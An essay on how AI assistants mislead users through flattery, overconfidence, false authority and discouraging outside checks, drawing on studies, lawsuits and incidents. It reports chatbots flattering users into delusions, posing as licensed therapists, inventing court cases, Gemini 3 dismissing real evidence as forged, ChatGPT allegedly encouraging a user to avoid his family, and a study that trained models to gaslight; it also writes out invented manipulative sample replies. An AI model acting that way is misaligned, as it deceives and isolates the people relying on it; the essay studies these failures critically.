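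This sample can't show how common such conversations are. The participants came forward because they had suffered, some of them through a support group, and the researchers dropped logs with no sign of delusion. One person supplied 31 per cent of the messages. The study had no comparison group of unharmed users, who may receive just as much praise. The logs also can't show that flattery caused the delusions. Messages about grand significance tended to come before longer stretches of conversation, but the user's excitement might explain both. The team had no medical records to show who was already ill. Moore and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits, and they warn against using their labels to detect delusions.

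*DelusionEval* (2026) tested current chatbots on 677 stretches of conversation from 18 such users and found that the chatbots still showed the behaviours Moore's team had labelled. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Google's models, found that they agree most with people who have an inflated view of themselves. Prompts that sought approval for such a view had an average sycophancy score of 3.27, compared with 1.72 for unethical proposals. The paper also argues that users who receive this approval come back for more and grow surer of themselves. That is plausible, but testing it would require following users over time.

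Few users seem worried about flattery. In the study of users' own reports, only about 0.26 per cent raised the danger of an inflated self-image. This may be because the problem is rare, or because the people it affects are the least likely to complain.

### Good work, nervous beginners and correct agreement

Some work is good, so an assistant that never praised anyone would be inaccurate. If a student's essay answers the question and supports each claim, the assistant should tell her, preferably with an example: "Your second paragraph deals with the strongest objection before the reader can raise it." She can check that against the page and use the same technique in her next essay, whereas "This is the best essay I've seen" gives her nothing to check. The assistant must also give only praise that it would have withheld from a worse essay. If it calls every draft "excellent", she can't tell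 whether this one is ready to hand in.

Beginners need slightly different feedback. Suppose a man of 60 writes his first computer program, it crashes, and he says he is too old for this. "Everyone's first program crashes. Yours has one missing bracket, on line 4, and the rest is right" is kind and, apart from a slight exaggeration, accurate. "You're a natural" would comfort him more, but only until the next crash. The assistant can reasonably leave his clumsy variable names for another day, since they don't affect how the program runs, but it must tell him about a fault that will delete his photographs.

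The same gentleness would be dangerous if he were frightened of wiring in an electric cooker, because his fear would be sensible. The assistant should tell him the job needs an electrician and that wanting to stop doesn't make him a coward. Nervous people are sometimes right to be afraid, and supporting them means helping them with what they are trying to achieve.

Correct agreement is the hardest of the three to judge, because a sycophantic assistant could use the same words. Suppose a user writes, "Antibiotics won't help my cold, will they?" and the assistant answers, "You're right, they won't." The reply is fine, since the claim is true and she can look it up. But if the assistant would also have agreed that antibiotics cure colds, its agreement should not make her any more confident, and she hasn't learned whether to trust it next time.

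A user can test whether a model is just agreeing with her by hiding her own opinion. The question "Do antibiotics help with colds?" gives a sycophantic model no opinion to agree with. She could also state the opposite of her view in a new conversation to see whether the model agrees with that too. If she is asking about a quarrel, she could describe it from the other person's side. These tests are imperfect because a model may guess from her wording what she hopes to hear.

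Making an assistant argue more wouldn't solve the problem. An assistant that objected to every third statement to seem independent would be as uninformative as one that always agreed. When the user is right, the assistant should say so, ideally with a reason she didn't already have.

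## Unfounded confidence and false authority

An assistant can mislead a user about how far to trust its answers, just as it can mislead her about herself through flattery. Unfounded confidence means sounding surer than the evidence allows. False authority means claiming credentials, sources, access or consensus that the assistant does not have.

Unfounded confidence and false authority can occur separately. An assistant that says "The pump has failed, no question" about a broken boiler may be far too sure, but it doesn't claim expertise. If it says "In my years as a heating engineer, I'd say it's probably the pump", it is suitably cautious about the fault but lying about its experience, since it has never worked as a heating engineer.

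### When "certain" means seventy per cent

Calibration is the match between how sure a speaker sounds and how often the speaker is right. Suppose an assistant calls 100 answers "certain" and 70 of them are right. Most people take "certain" to mean close to 100 per cent, so the word overstates the assistant's reliability by about 30 points. If the assistant had called the same answers "about 70 per cent likely", it would have been well calibrated, even with the same 30 mistakes.

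Researchers often measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error. They group answers by how confident the speaker was, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Suppose an assistant has a gap of 30 points on one group of 100 answers. It gives another 100 answers as "70 per cent likely" and gets 68 right, a gap of 2 points. Its expected calibration error is 16 points.

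An assistant can be well calibrated without showing users which answers to check. If it called every answer "70 per cent likely" and was right 70 per cent of the time, it would have no calibration error, but its wording wouldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A second measure, the area under the curve (AUC), captures that distinction as the chance that the assistant expresses more confidence in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

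Overconfidence is a pattern of sounding surer than one's record justifies, so a single confident mistake doesn't prove it. If a forecaster gives a 90 per cent chance of a dry day, it should still rain about one time in ten, and an assistant that repeats a misprint from a good encyclopedia has made an honest error. Indifference to truth is worse than overconfidence. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit* contrasts the liar, who keeps track of the truth in order to hide it, with the bullshitter, who doesn't care whether what he says is true.

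The probabilities that a language model assigns to its answers can help separate the right answers from the wrong ones. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested this in three older models and found an AUC of about 0.75 for GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 on multiple-choice questions, and 0.78 for a version of GPT-4o on trivia. The models therefore had useful information about their own mistakes, but their ordinary replies mostly left it out. Some philosophers think that Frankfurt's second description fits chatbots, because a language model produces likely words whether or not they are true. This view goes too far if it means that nothing in a model tracks the truth.

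### What readers make of the tone

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine models from 2023, including GPT-4, LLaMA-2 and Claude, on 284 multiple-choice questions. When given only the question, the models expressed confidence or doubt in about 5 per cent of answers. When the instructions encouraged them to explain their answers or say how sure they were, they expressed certainty more often than doubt. Of the answers that expressed certainty, 47 per cent were wrong, compared with 68 per cent of those that expressed doubt.

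The researchers then showed 25 people difficult questions about capital cities, each with the opening words of a reply, such as "I'm certain it's". Participants could rely on the answer or look it up later. They relied on both confident openings and plain statements such as "The answer is" nearly 90 per cent of the time, and looked up about 90 per cent of the hesitant ones. When an assistant leaves out a doubt it ought to mention, the effect is therefore much the same as adding a word like "definitely".

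Readers can learn to distrust a confident tone, but they can then be slow to trust it again when it becomes reliable. In another part of the study, participants played 50 rounds, found out after each one whether they had been right to rely on the assistant, and lost a point whenever they trusted a wrong answer. One group received five confidently wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. Their scores were still lower in the later rounds, when confident wording had become a reliable sign of a right answer. Each group had only 25 people, and the questions were about facts such as capital cities, so the size of the effect may not be the same for more serious questions, such as a diagnosis.

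*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger experiment, in which 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions using any sources they liked. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right half the time. Some saw a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", on half of those answers. They agreed with the system less often and got more questions right than people who saw no hedges. Impersonal wording, such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems", had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

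The researchers attached hedges at random to right and wrong answers, so the hedges didn't indicate which answers to doubt. The hedges probably helped by making people more careful in general. In an exploratory analysis, the improvement came from people accepting fewer wrong answers, though they still accepted some.

Longer explanations can also make people more confident in an answer than the evidence justifies. Steyvers and colleagues had 301 people estimate how likely a model's answer was to be right, using only its explanation. With ordinary explanations, their AUC, which measures how well the estimates separated right answers from wrong ones, was about 0.6. That is barely better than guessing (0.5) and well below the models' own AUC. In a second experiment, the researchers compared long explanations, short explanations, and replies that gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am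 somewhat sure". GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median length of 115 words and its short ones 34. People trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than none, but the longer explanations made them no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

These participants had some excuse for overestimating the models, because the researchers had deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. As a result, GPT-3.5 was right on only 55 per cent of them. The same trust would have been more justified on easier, everyday questions.

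Steyvers and colleagues also simulated an assistant whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, by counting only the cases in which it did. People's estimates of its accuracy improved, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not. They could see when the model was likely to be wrong, but didn't know enough to choose a better answer. Kim's participants could check other sources and did get more answers right, so an honest expression of uncertainty is most useful to people who can check the answer elsewhere.

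### Whether newer models hedge reliably

The user experiments above used models that companies have since replaced. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 newer ones, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. They examined whether each model uses hedges consistently by its own standards. For example, a reader could get used to a model that uses "perhaps" for answers it is almost sure of, as long as it always does so.

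A model's confidence in a sentence was estimated by having the model answer the same question several more times and using another model to count how many of the new answers contradicted the sentence. If two out of ten did, the confidence was 80 per cent. These figures were then averaged over every sentence in which the model had used a given phrase.

The phrases were poor guides to a model's confidence. A model's "I think" and "possibly" often stood for similar average levels of confidence, and these averages shifted from one kind of question to another. For GPT-5, the average for a phrase differed from the confidence in individual sentences by 11 points on new questions of the same kind and by 26 points on questions of a different kind. Gemini 3.1 Pro had smaller gaps of 8 and 12 points, but the averages for its phrases hardly differed from one another, and their order changed a good deal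 between tasks. Most models ranked their phrases fairly consistently, but for several of them, much of that consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging at all.

This method measures how consistent a model's answers are. A model that gives the same wrong date ten times scores 100 per cent for confidence, so the test can't show how often the hedges would warn a reader of a real mistake. The test also involved no readers and no Claude models. Together with Kim's results, however, it suggests that hedges from current assistants may make people careful at the wrong times.

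Another way to show uncertainty is to display it separately from the text. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people answered medical questions with help from a language model, and some conditions displayed uncertainty information alongside its answers. Many people checked the answers even when they saw no uncertainty information, because they knew that AI makes mistakes. Links and a search tool on the page may also have prompted them to check. Others didn't check, and one explained that "AI was enough". Some complained that they couldn't tell where the certainty values came from.

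### The savings advice with unfounded confidence

The saver with £20,000 could get her usual recommendation like this:

> Keep six months' spending where it is and put the rest in the bond. You won't need that money in the next two years. Interest rates are coming down, and your present account will be paying less than 3 per cent by Christmas. This is the right choice for you.

The assistant states two guesses as facts, though it doesn't claim to be an adviser or to have seen any special data. It can't know that her boiler will last or that she will keep her job, and nobody can be sure what her account will pay by Christmas. "If rates fall, the bond will look better" would make the same point honestly.

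The assistant can state the extra £120 a year without a hedge because it is simple arithmetic. Using the same tone for the forecast hides the fact that the forecast is uncertain. A user who suspects this can ask, "Which parts of that do you know, and which are you guessing?" or ask the original question again in a new conversation. If the forecast changes but the tone doesn't, the tone is not a sign of how reliable the forecast is.

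### Invented experts, documents and access

False authority takes several forms, and a user would have to check each in a different way. The examples are invented.

| Claim | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | "I'm a licensed therapist." | Nothing could make it true, since licensing bodies register people |
| Experience | "I've treated hundreds of dogs with this." | Nothing could make it true of a program that has treated none |
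| Sources | "A 2019 court ruling says your landlord must pay." | Finding the ruling and reading what it says |
| Access | "I've checked the airline's system and your seat is safe." | Whether the product has a connection to the airline |
| Consensus | "Every economist agrees." | A survey, or a statement from a professional body |

The last three claims can be true. An assistant with web search may have read the ruling, and one connected to a travel company's bookings may have checked the seat. ChatGPT told Allan Brooks that it had reported their conversation to OpenAI, but it had no way to do so.

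Shi and colleagues include both problems in "simulated authority", a category that covers authoritative tones and adopted roles such as doctor or lawyer. They added the category after reading reports of chatbots that presented themselves as licensed therapists, tax advisers or government officials and then gave specific guidance. The reports came from public databases of AI incidents, which record accounts from journalists and others, not legal findings.

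Therapist characters have attracted the most official attention. In June 2025 the Consumer Federation of America and other groups asked the US Federal Trade Commission and state authorities to investigate Character.AI and Meta. They alleged that chatbots on the companies' platforms claimed to be licensed therapists and promised confidentiality that they couldn't provide. In August 2025 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, opened an investigation into both companies over similar concerns. Neither the complaint nor the investigation establishes that either company broke the law.

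Character.AI has answered such criticism by pointing to notices in its app saying that the characters aren't real people. A notice helps if the user remembers it when it matters. Suppose a user has chatted with a therapist character for weeks and then asks, "Are you actually qualified? I'm thinking of stopping my tablets." She is no longer role-playing, and an answer in character would be a false statement about the treatment of a real illness. The character should say that it is a program with no licence and that she should talk to whoever prescribed the tablets before she stops taking them.

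Invented sources have led to firmer findings. In the case Kim and colleagues mention, a New York lawyer filed a brief in 2023 citing court decisions ChatGPT had made up. When he had asked whether one of the cases was real, ChatGPT answered that it was and that he could find the others in well-known legal databases. The judge fined him, a colleague and their firm $5,000. The court established that the decisions didn't exist, but its ruling concerned the lawyers' conduct and made no finding against OpenAI. In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to repay part of its fee for a report to the Australian government after an academic noticed references to works that didn't exist. In the corrected version, Deloitte disclosed that it had used a GPT-4o system.

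A fake reference is persuasive partly because it looks easy to check, so a reader who sees a case name, a court and a year assumes that someone has checked them. The lawyer did try to check the cases, but he asked the system that had invented them, so its answer was not independent evidence that they existed.

Models seem to fabricate information only rarely, even when told to manipulate. Sabour and colleagues gave an assistant a list of manipulative tactics, and it used fabricated information in 3.9 per cent of its replies about money and 1.9 per cent of those about emotional problems. Yue and colleagues also found that models rarely faked authority, though their simulated users showed markedly less resistance when models did.

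### The savings advice with false authority

The tone of this version is more cautious than that of the last one:

> I'd probably keep six months' spending where it is and put the rest in the bond, though it's a close call. In my twenty years as a financial adviser, I've met very few savers who regretted fixing. I've also looked at your bank's figures, and hardly anyone asks for the money back early. A 2023 study of British savers came to the same conclusion.

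"Probably" and "a close call" describe the choice fairly. But the assistant invented the twenty years, the bank's figures and the study, so the saver has only its opinion to weigh. The reply may also discourage her from calling an independent adviser, because she thinks she has just heard from one.

If the assistant had found a real study, it could have named the study, said what it compared and linked to it. The user could then have discovered that the savers in the study had much more money than she does, which would be a good reason to ignore it.

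### When it is reasonable to defer

Relying on authority is often reasonable. People believe pharmacists about drugs and timetables about trains, and they would make more mistakes if they worked everything out for themselves. The philosopher Joseph Raz applied a similar idea to obedience. In his view, an authority is normally legitimate if someone would act better on the reasons that apply to them by following its directions than by following their own judgement.

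Linda Zagzebski's *Epistemic Authority* (2012) extends this to belief. On her account, I am justified in deferring if I conscientiously judge that I'm more likely to reach the truth by believing what the authority believes than by trying to work it out myself. The authority's belief then replaces my own reasons rather than adding to them. If a pharmacist tells me that two drugs are dangerous together, I shouldn't weigh her opinion against my hunch that they are fine.

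By this test, the participants in Steyvers's experiments were often right to defer. On the multiple-choice questions, they gave the model's answer 82 per cent of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33 per cent of the time and the model was right 39 per cent of the time. But a model can be more reliable than the user and still not be reliable enough to act on. A 39 per cent chance of being right is too low to justify taking a drug, for example. The user can often do better than either her own guess or the model's answer by looking the answer up.

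A user needs grounds for believing that an assistant is more reliable than she is. One is a track record on the same kind of question. An assistant that has correctly explained compound interest fifty times has shown that it understands interest, but not that it knows the withdrawal terms of a particular bank's bond. The assistant also needs the relevant competence, which may include access to current information, and the user needs some way to notice when it fails. She will discover an error in a train timetable when the train doesn't come, but she may not discover that pension advice was bad for thirty years.

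Jennifer Lackey has objected to Zagzebski's idea that an authority's word should replace a person's own reasons, because the person would then have no grounds for rejecting the authority when it says something outrageous. Lackey would treat experts more like advisers, whose testimony is strong evidence to weigh alongside one's own reasons. Her objection is especially strong for chatbots, since the same program can answer one question very well and invent a court case on the next, in the same tone. Users should keep weighing their own reasons for doubt, even when they expect the assistant to be right.

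A model can be more accurate than the user and still claim authority falsely. Suppose an assistant identifies rashes better than most family doctors and writes, "As a dermatologist, I'm confident this is eczema." The diagnosis may well be right, but the user will take the title to mean that the writer has trained and passed examinations, owes her a duty of care and could lose a licence for negligence. None of this is true. If the assistant has results from tests on similar photographs, it could describe those instead. That would give her a real reason to trust it about eczema without suggesting that it is equally good at setting a dose of steroids.

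### Many facts, not all of them true

Users are less able to notice failures when a reply contains more claims than they can check. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*) studied this. In the study, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom talked to language models instructed to change their minds about a political issue, and rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after.

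Instructing the model to supply facts and evidence was the most effective approach. It moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Storytelling and appeals to people's moral values were less persuasive than facts. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

The researchers used an AI system with web search to check 466,769 claims, and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81 per cent of the claims were more accurate than not, but accuracy fell in several of the conditions that made models more persuasive. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions,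 they estimated that nearly 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate.

The evidence suggests that the false claims did not make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, its claims became slightly less accurate and it became no more persuasive. Across all conditions, inaccurate claims did not add to persuasiveness once the analysis accounted for the total number of claims. The errors seem to be a by-product of making so many factual claims at once. In one experiment, a different training method made models more accurate without any measurable loss of persuasiveness.

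*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and were paid for about eight hours of preparation. AI moved opinion 4.6 points further than they did. In a separate test, AI increased donations to Save the Children, relative to a neutral conversation, by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did. The donations came out of a £1 bonus, so the sums were small.

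The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited it to roughly human length and speed, it no longer had an advantage over debaters who had since received extra coaching, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, so the unrestricted AI made a checkable claim about every 23 seconds, far too fast for anyone to look each one up.

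The AI was more persuasive than the human persuaders, but not because it sounded more certain. It used fewer words of emphasis than they did, though also fewer hedges. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People also barely noticed inaccurate claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether people thought the persuader had "lied or made things up", and inaccurate claims were as closely linked as accurate ones to people feeling that they had learned a lot.

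These findings don't show that ordinary assistants behave like this. The researchers had told the models to persuade, and paid volunteers may put up with more political argument than most users would. Some of the models were also more accurate than the human persuaders. The effect on opinion shrank from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. It also isn't clear why the number of claims matters. People may weigh each claim, or they may take a long list of facts as a sign that the speaker knows the subject. In the second case, a reply full of statistics can have the same effect as an invented qualification.

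An assistant shouldn't withhold true and relevant facts just because they are persuasive. It can make them easier to check by first giving the two or three that matter most, with their sources, and then offering more.

### A flat "no" and a buried "yes"

A firm tone is right when the evidence is strong. If a parent asks whether the measles vaccine causes autism, the assistant should answer, "No. Studies of more than a million children have found no link." Scientists agree on this, and the parent can look up the studies. Adding "but some people disagree, and science is never certain" would sound humble but misrepresent the evidence by suggesting that the question is still open.

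That certainty is justified only for the question the parent asked. If she then asks whether the vaccine has side effects, another "no" would be false, since the vaccine can cause a fever and, rarely, a serious allergic reaction. If she mentions a study that worried her, the assistant should explain what is wrong with it, because repeating "no" more firmly would ask her to defer without giving her a reason.

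Too much hedging is also bad calibration. Suppose someone asks whether he can add bleach to the acidic descaler already in his toilet, and the assistant replies, "Cleaning products vary, and some combinations may not be ideal in certain circumstances. You might wish to consult the labels or a professional." The right answer is "No. They can release chlorine gas, which can injure or kill you." Nothing in the first reply is false, but he could easily read it as permission. Zhou and colleagues tested a milder version of this mistake by attaching doubts to some correct answers about capital cities, and participants' scores fell in those rounds too.

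Heavy hedging, like a needless referral to a doctor, is mostly just unhelpful. But if every reply ends with "I may be wrong, so please verify this", users can't tell from it which replies are uncertain. "I'm sure that mixing bleach with acid releases chlorine, but I don't know whether your descaler is acidic, so look for an acid in the ingredients" is more useful, because the user learns which part is uncertain and how to check it.

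## Discouraging checks and cutting off other advice

A model's tone is a poor guide to its accuracy, so users need to be able to check its claims elsewhere. An assistant discourages checks when it leads a user to distrust whatever could show her that it is wrong, including documents, experts, relatives, and her own eyes and memory. The harm can outlast the conversation, because a user who has stopped checking will also miss the assistant's later mistakes.

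The saver with £20,000 could get her usual recommendation like this:

> Keep six months' spending where it is and put the rest in the bond. You don't need to read the terms, because I've taken everything into account. Comparison sites only push the banks that pay them. You told me earlier that you were happy to lock the money away, so I'm not sure why you're worried now. I wouldn't mention it to your brother. If he tells you to wait, that will just show he hasn't understood.

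In its remark about the bond's terms, the assistant tells her that checking is unnecessary, but it hasn't seen those terms. Some claims don't need checking, such as the claim that 4.2 is more than 3.6.

The remark about comparison sites discredits another source. Some of these sites do earn commission, which makes the warning sound well informed, but commission doesn't change the withdrawal rules that a site copies from the bank. *MHSafeEval* (2026), a test of AI counsellors, includes a more dangerous example, in which a client says he is afraid of taking medication and the counsellor replies that "your doctor makes tons of money out of that". A real conflict of interest is worth mentioning, but an assistant that mentions conflicts only in other people's advice is protecting its own advice.

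The saver never said she was happy to lock the money away. Telling her that she did is gaslighting, which means leading a person to distrust their own accurate perception, memory or judgement. She can scroll up to check what she said in a typed chat, but she usually has no such record of a spoken conversation, such as what a clerk told her at the bank last week.

The last two sentences present her brother as unable to understand. Losing him as a source of help is worse for her than losing a website, because he might notice that something is wrong without her asking.

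### When disagreement counts as proof

The assistant can count the brother's approval of the bond as support for its advice, and his objection as a sign that he "hasn't understood", as it predicted. An argument is self-sealing when disagreement with its claim is counted as evidence for it.

Probability theory shows the mistake. Before someone asks an expert about a claim, her confidence in it should equal the average of what it would be after each possible answer, weighted by how likely that answer is:

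P(claim) = P(claim | yes) × P(yes) + P(claim | no) × P(no)

ChatGPT told Allan Brooks that experts were ignoring him because his findings were so serious. Suppose, with invented figures, that he began 50 per cent sure he had broken encryption, and expected experts to confirm a real discovery 80 per cent of the time and a false one 5 per cent of the time. Confirmation should then raise his confidence to about 94 per cent, and silence, which counts here as a failure to confirm, should lower it to about 17 per cent. ChatGPT's explanation implied that silence should raise his confidence too. Both outcomes can't raise it, because the two resulting levels of confidence, weighted by how likely each outcome is, must average to the 50 per cent he started with.

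A cover-up would make silence less informative. If experts were equally likely to stay silent about a real discovery and a false one, Brooks should have kept his estimate at 50 per cent. Silence could support his claim only if experts were more likely to confirm a false discovery than a real one, which is implausible. So a story about suppression can explain why evidence is missing, but it doesn't normally make the missing evidence count in favour of the claim.

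A self-sealing argument is harder to correct than a single false statement. If the assistant only says that the bond allows early withdrawal, the user can settle the matter by checking the bank's page. In a self-sealing argument, the assistant also tells her how to interpret the page, the bank and anyone who points to them. The harder her brother argues, the more he fits the assistant's description, and to give up the claim she would have to rethink everything she has dismissed so far.

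Such a claim can still be true, because companies have hidden real dangers and denied them when challenged. But the people who exposed those dangers could usually produce a memo or a measurement that others could examine.

### Gemini 3 and the date

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, tried Google's Gemini 3 on 17 November 2025, the day before its release, and it refused to accept that the year was 2025. The review *Gemini 3 Pro is a vast intelligence with no spine* quotes his post about the exchange. He kept giving the model articles and images, "and it kept insisting it was all fake". It accused him of using generative AI to fool it, listed the "dead giveaways" in real Wikipedia entries, and cited tiny details in image-search thumbnails as signs of forgery.

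Karpathy then realised he had forgotten to turn on the search tool, and suspected he had an early version with out-of-date standing instructions. According to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*, the model's training data ended in 2024. Once the model could search, it accepted the date and apologised for "gaslighting you when you were the one telling the truth the whole time".

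Some suspicion was reasonable, since people try to trick chatbots and a model without search can't verify a screenshot. A fair reply would have been, "My training data ends in 2024, so I can't tell what today's date is. Your phone is a better guide." Instead, Gemini treated each piece of evidence as another forgery, so Karpathy couldn't correct it with anything he supplied.

He found this amusing and never doubted the date, so the exchange shows a model disputing plain evidence but not a user losing confidence in his memory. An elderly man who had lost track of the year might have begun to distrust his newspaper. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat had already argued with a user about the year.

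Alice Blair describes a less visible version in *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*. She asked Gemini 3 to edit a newsletter of real AI news, and the reasoning summary that Google displays showed that Gemini treated the newsletter as fiction set in 2025. *Gemini 3 Pro is a vast intelligence with no spine* reports that the edits gave no hint of this, so someone who read only the edits would have had nothing to challenge. The review also mentions a programmer who said that Gemini sometimes doubted web search results, so access to better evidence doesn't always end the dispute.

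### What gaslighting research has measured

The word "gaslighting" comes from a 1944 film in which a husband dims and brightens the gas lamps and tells his wife that she is imagining it. In *Can a Large Language Model be a Gaslighter?*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models could learn similar behaviour. They used a method called DeepCoG, in which ChatGPT planned ways to make an invented person think badly of himself and then wrote conversations that carried out the plans. The assistant usually played a psychologist, and the instructions told the simulated user to cooperate. The method produced 2,000 conversations, averaging about 14 messages each.

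The researchers trained three small open-weight models on most of these conversations to make the models worse. They also had ChatGPT write safe replies to replace the gaslighting ones, and used both sets of replies to make the models better. They then tested each model by asking it to continue parts of conversations it hadn't seen in training. GPT-4 scored the replies from 0 to 5 on eight measures, such as how supportive they were and how likely to cause self-doubt, depression or confusion.

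| Model | Fall in overall score after gaslighting training | Rise after the best safety training | Self-doubt score before safety training | Self-doubt score after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 29.3% | 9.6% | 1.14 | 0.42 |
| Vicuna | 26.8% | 26.2% | 1.69 | 0.36 |
| Mistral | 31.8% | 11.5% | 1.09 | 0.37 |

A higher overall score means less gaslighting, but a higher self-doubt score is worse. Even before the harmful training, Vicuna and Mistral gave worse replies when the conversation so far contained more gaslighting. Other chatbots had continued Brooks's story in much the same way.

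Ordinary tests would probably have missed the change. On 200 dangerous questions of the kind a safety test might include, the gaslighting models did about as well as before, and Mistral did better. Vicuna's score on a general helpfulness test rose slightly, from 6.11 to 6.17, after the more harmful of the two training methods. A developer who looked only at these results could release a model that answered questions well but undermined the people asking them.

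The study is weaker evidence about how assistants treat real users, because no real users took part and the researchers set out to produce the behaviour. Yue and colleagues, who didn't train their models to gaslight, found no outright denial of facts in 13,000 simulated conversations. Li and colleagues also use "gaslighting" more broadly than the film does. In one of their examples, a chatbot tells a keen traveller who has failed a maths test that his passion for travel may have distracted him. That may be an unkind guess, but it doesn't dispute anything he saw or remembered.

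People also disagreed about the scores. When two people rescored 248 replies, their scores for self-doubt had a correlation of 0.54, where 1 would mean they ranked the replies identically. GPT-4's scores correlated more strongly with each person's, at 0.70 and 0.62, so it was a reasonable substitute for a human judge, although people find self-doubt hard to judge.

The researchers' remedy might also reward flattery. They wanted the safe assistant always to provide encouragement and comfort, and their measures reward support and empathy. None of the eight assesses whether a reply is true, so an assistant might score very well without correcting a user who has misremembered something.

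### Messages about family and friends

El-Sayed and colleagues imagine an AI that convinces someone they have no friends, which leads the person to self-harm. Several lawsuits allege that ChatGPT has isolated real people, but the families' lawyers chose which messages to quote.

Zane Shamblin died by suicide in July 2025, aged 23. His parents sued OpenAI in the Superior Court in Los Angeles on 6 November 2025 (Shamblin v. OpenAI). They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to isolate himself from human contact, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). In *ChatGPT told them they were special*, Bellan and Silberling (2025) quote a message from the chat logs in the lawsuit, which ChatGPT sent him when he was avoiding contact with his mother on her birthday: "you don't owe anyone your presence just because a 'calendar' said birthday".

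Bellan and Silberling report that Shamblin had never told ChatGPT anything to suggest a bad relationship with his family. ChatGPT gave him permission to avoid his mother without any sign that he needed protection from her. Similar advice from a friend could be good for someone whose mother hits them.

CNN's reporters read thousands of his messages and found that ChatGPT "repeatedly encouraged him" to stop communicating with his family (as reported in Deseret News, 2025). The month before he died, his parents saw that he hadn't left his apartment for several days and sent the police to check on him. When he asked ChatGPT how to answer their worried texts, its reply began "You don't owe". But in another message, ChatGPT told him that there were people who could help.

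It is harder to establish how far the messages isolated Shamblin than what they said. He had been struggling with depression and unemployment, according to The Express Tribune, and depressed people often withdraw without any encouragement. This tendency also makes such messages more dangerous, because relatives may be the only ones who notice how ill someone has become.

The Shamblin case is one of seven announced together by the Social Media Victims Law Center, a firm representing the plaintiffs. All seven people first used ChatGPT for general help, such as schoolwork, recipes or spiritual guidance. One of them, Hannah Madden, alleges that ChatGPT encouraged her to leave her job and isolate herself from her family as part of a spiritual awakening, according to TechRepublic's *Seven More Lawsuits Allege ChatGPT Drove Suicides, Psychosis*. If that is accurate, she could easily have dismissed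 her relatives' alarm as a failure to understand the awakening.

OpenAI disputes a similar account in a separate case over the death of Adam Raine, a teenager. According to PolitiFact, the company said in a court filing that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. A lawyer for his family called the attempt to shift liability disingenuous. The count is relevant but doesn't refute the account, because a chatbot can repeatedly recommend "someone you trust" and still talk a user out of confiding in his mother. A court would need to see what ChatGPT wrote when Raine mentioned particular people.

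### Scam sites, repeated reassurance and stubborn users

An assistant sometimes has to discredit a source and point the user to a better one. Suppose a man wants to invest with a firm that promises 12 per cent a year and has found a website saying that the firm holds a licence. The assistant should tell him not to rely on that site or ring the number on it, because fraudsters build pages like this. It should also tell him to look the firm up on the Financial Conduct Authority's own register and use the contact details there.

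The fraudsters may already have warned him that his bank will try to stop him because it wants to keep his money. The assistant may warn him that the fraudsters will call its advice ignorant. Although each side has predicted the other's objections, he can still test the assistant's claim against a public register that neither side controls. If the firm appears there with the same phone number, the assistant was probably wrong to call it a fake.

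Compulsive reassurance-seeking is a harder case because checking can be part of the illness. Some people with obsessive-compulsive disorder ask again and again whether they locked the door or caught a disease. Each answer calms them briefly, and then the doubt comes back. In a common treatment, they practise leaving the question unanswered. If a woman has told the assistant she is in this treatment and asks about the same door for the fifth time, it can reply, "I've answered this today, and you said your therapist wants you to let the doubt pass. I'd stick with that. If something has changed, you can tell me what."

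This discourages a check without asking her to rely on the assistant instead of other people. The plan came from her therapist, and another answer would tell her nothing new. The last sentence matters because people with health anxiety also get ill. But the assistant shouldn't diagnose a compulsion just because someone keeps asking. She may be repeating the question because the first four answers were unclear.

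The third case is a user who keeps rejecting a correct answer. Giving in would be polite but wouldn't help the user, and some models do it readily. *Spatiotemporal Sycophancy* (2026) tested models on questions about videos, then had the user falsely say their answers were wrong. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 66.9 to 61.0 per cent, and Qwen3-VL's from 65.8 to 23.7. Qwen3-VL's accuracy still fell to 32.8 per cent when the researchers removed random variation from its replies, so chance doesn't explain the reversals.

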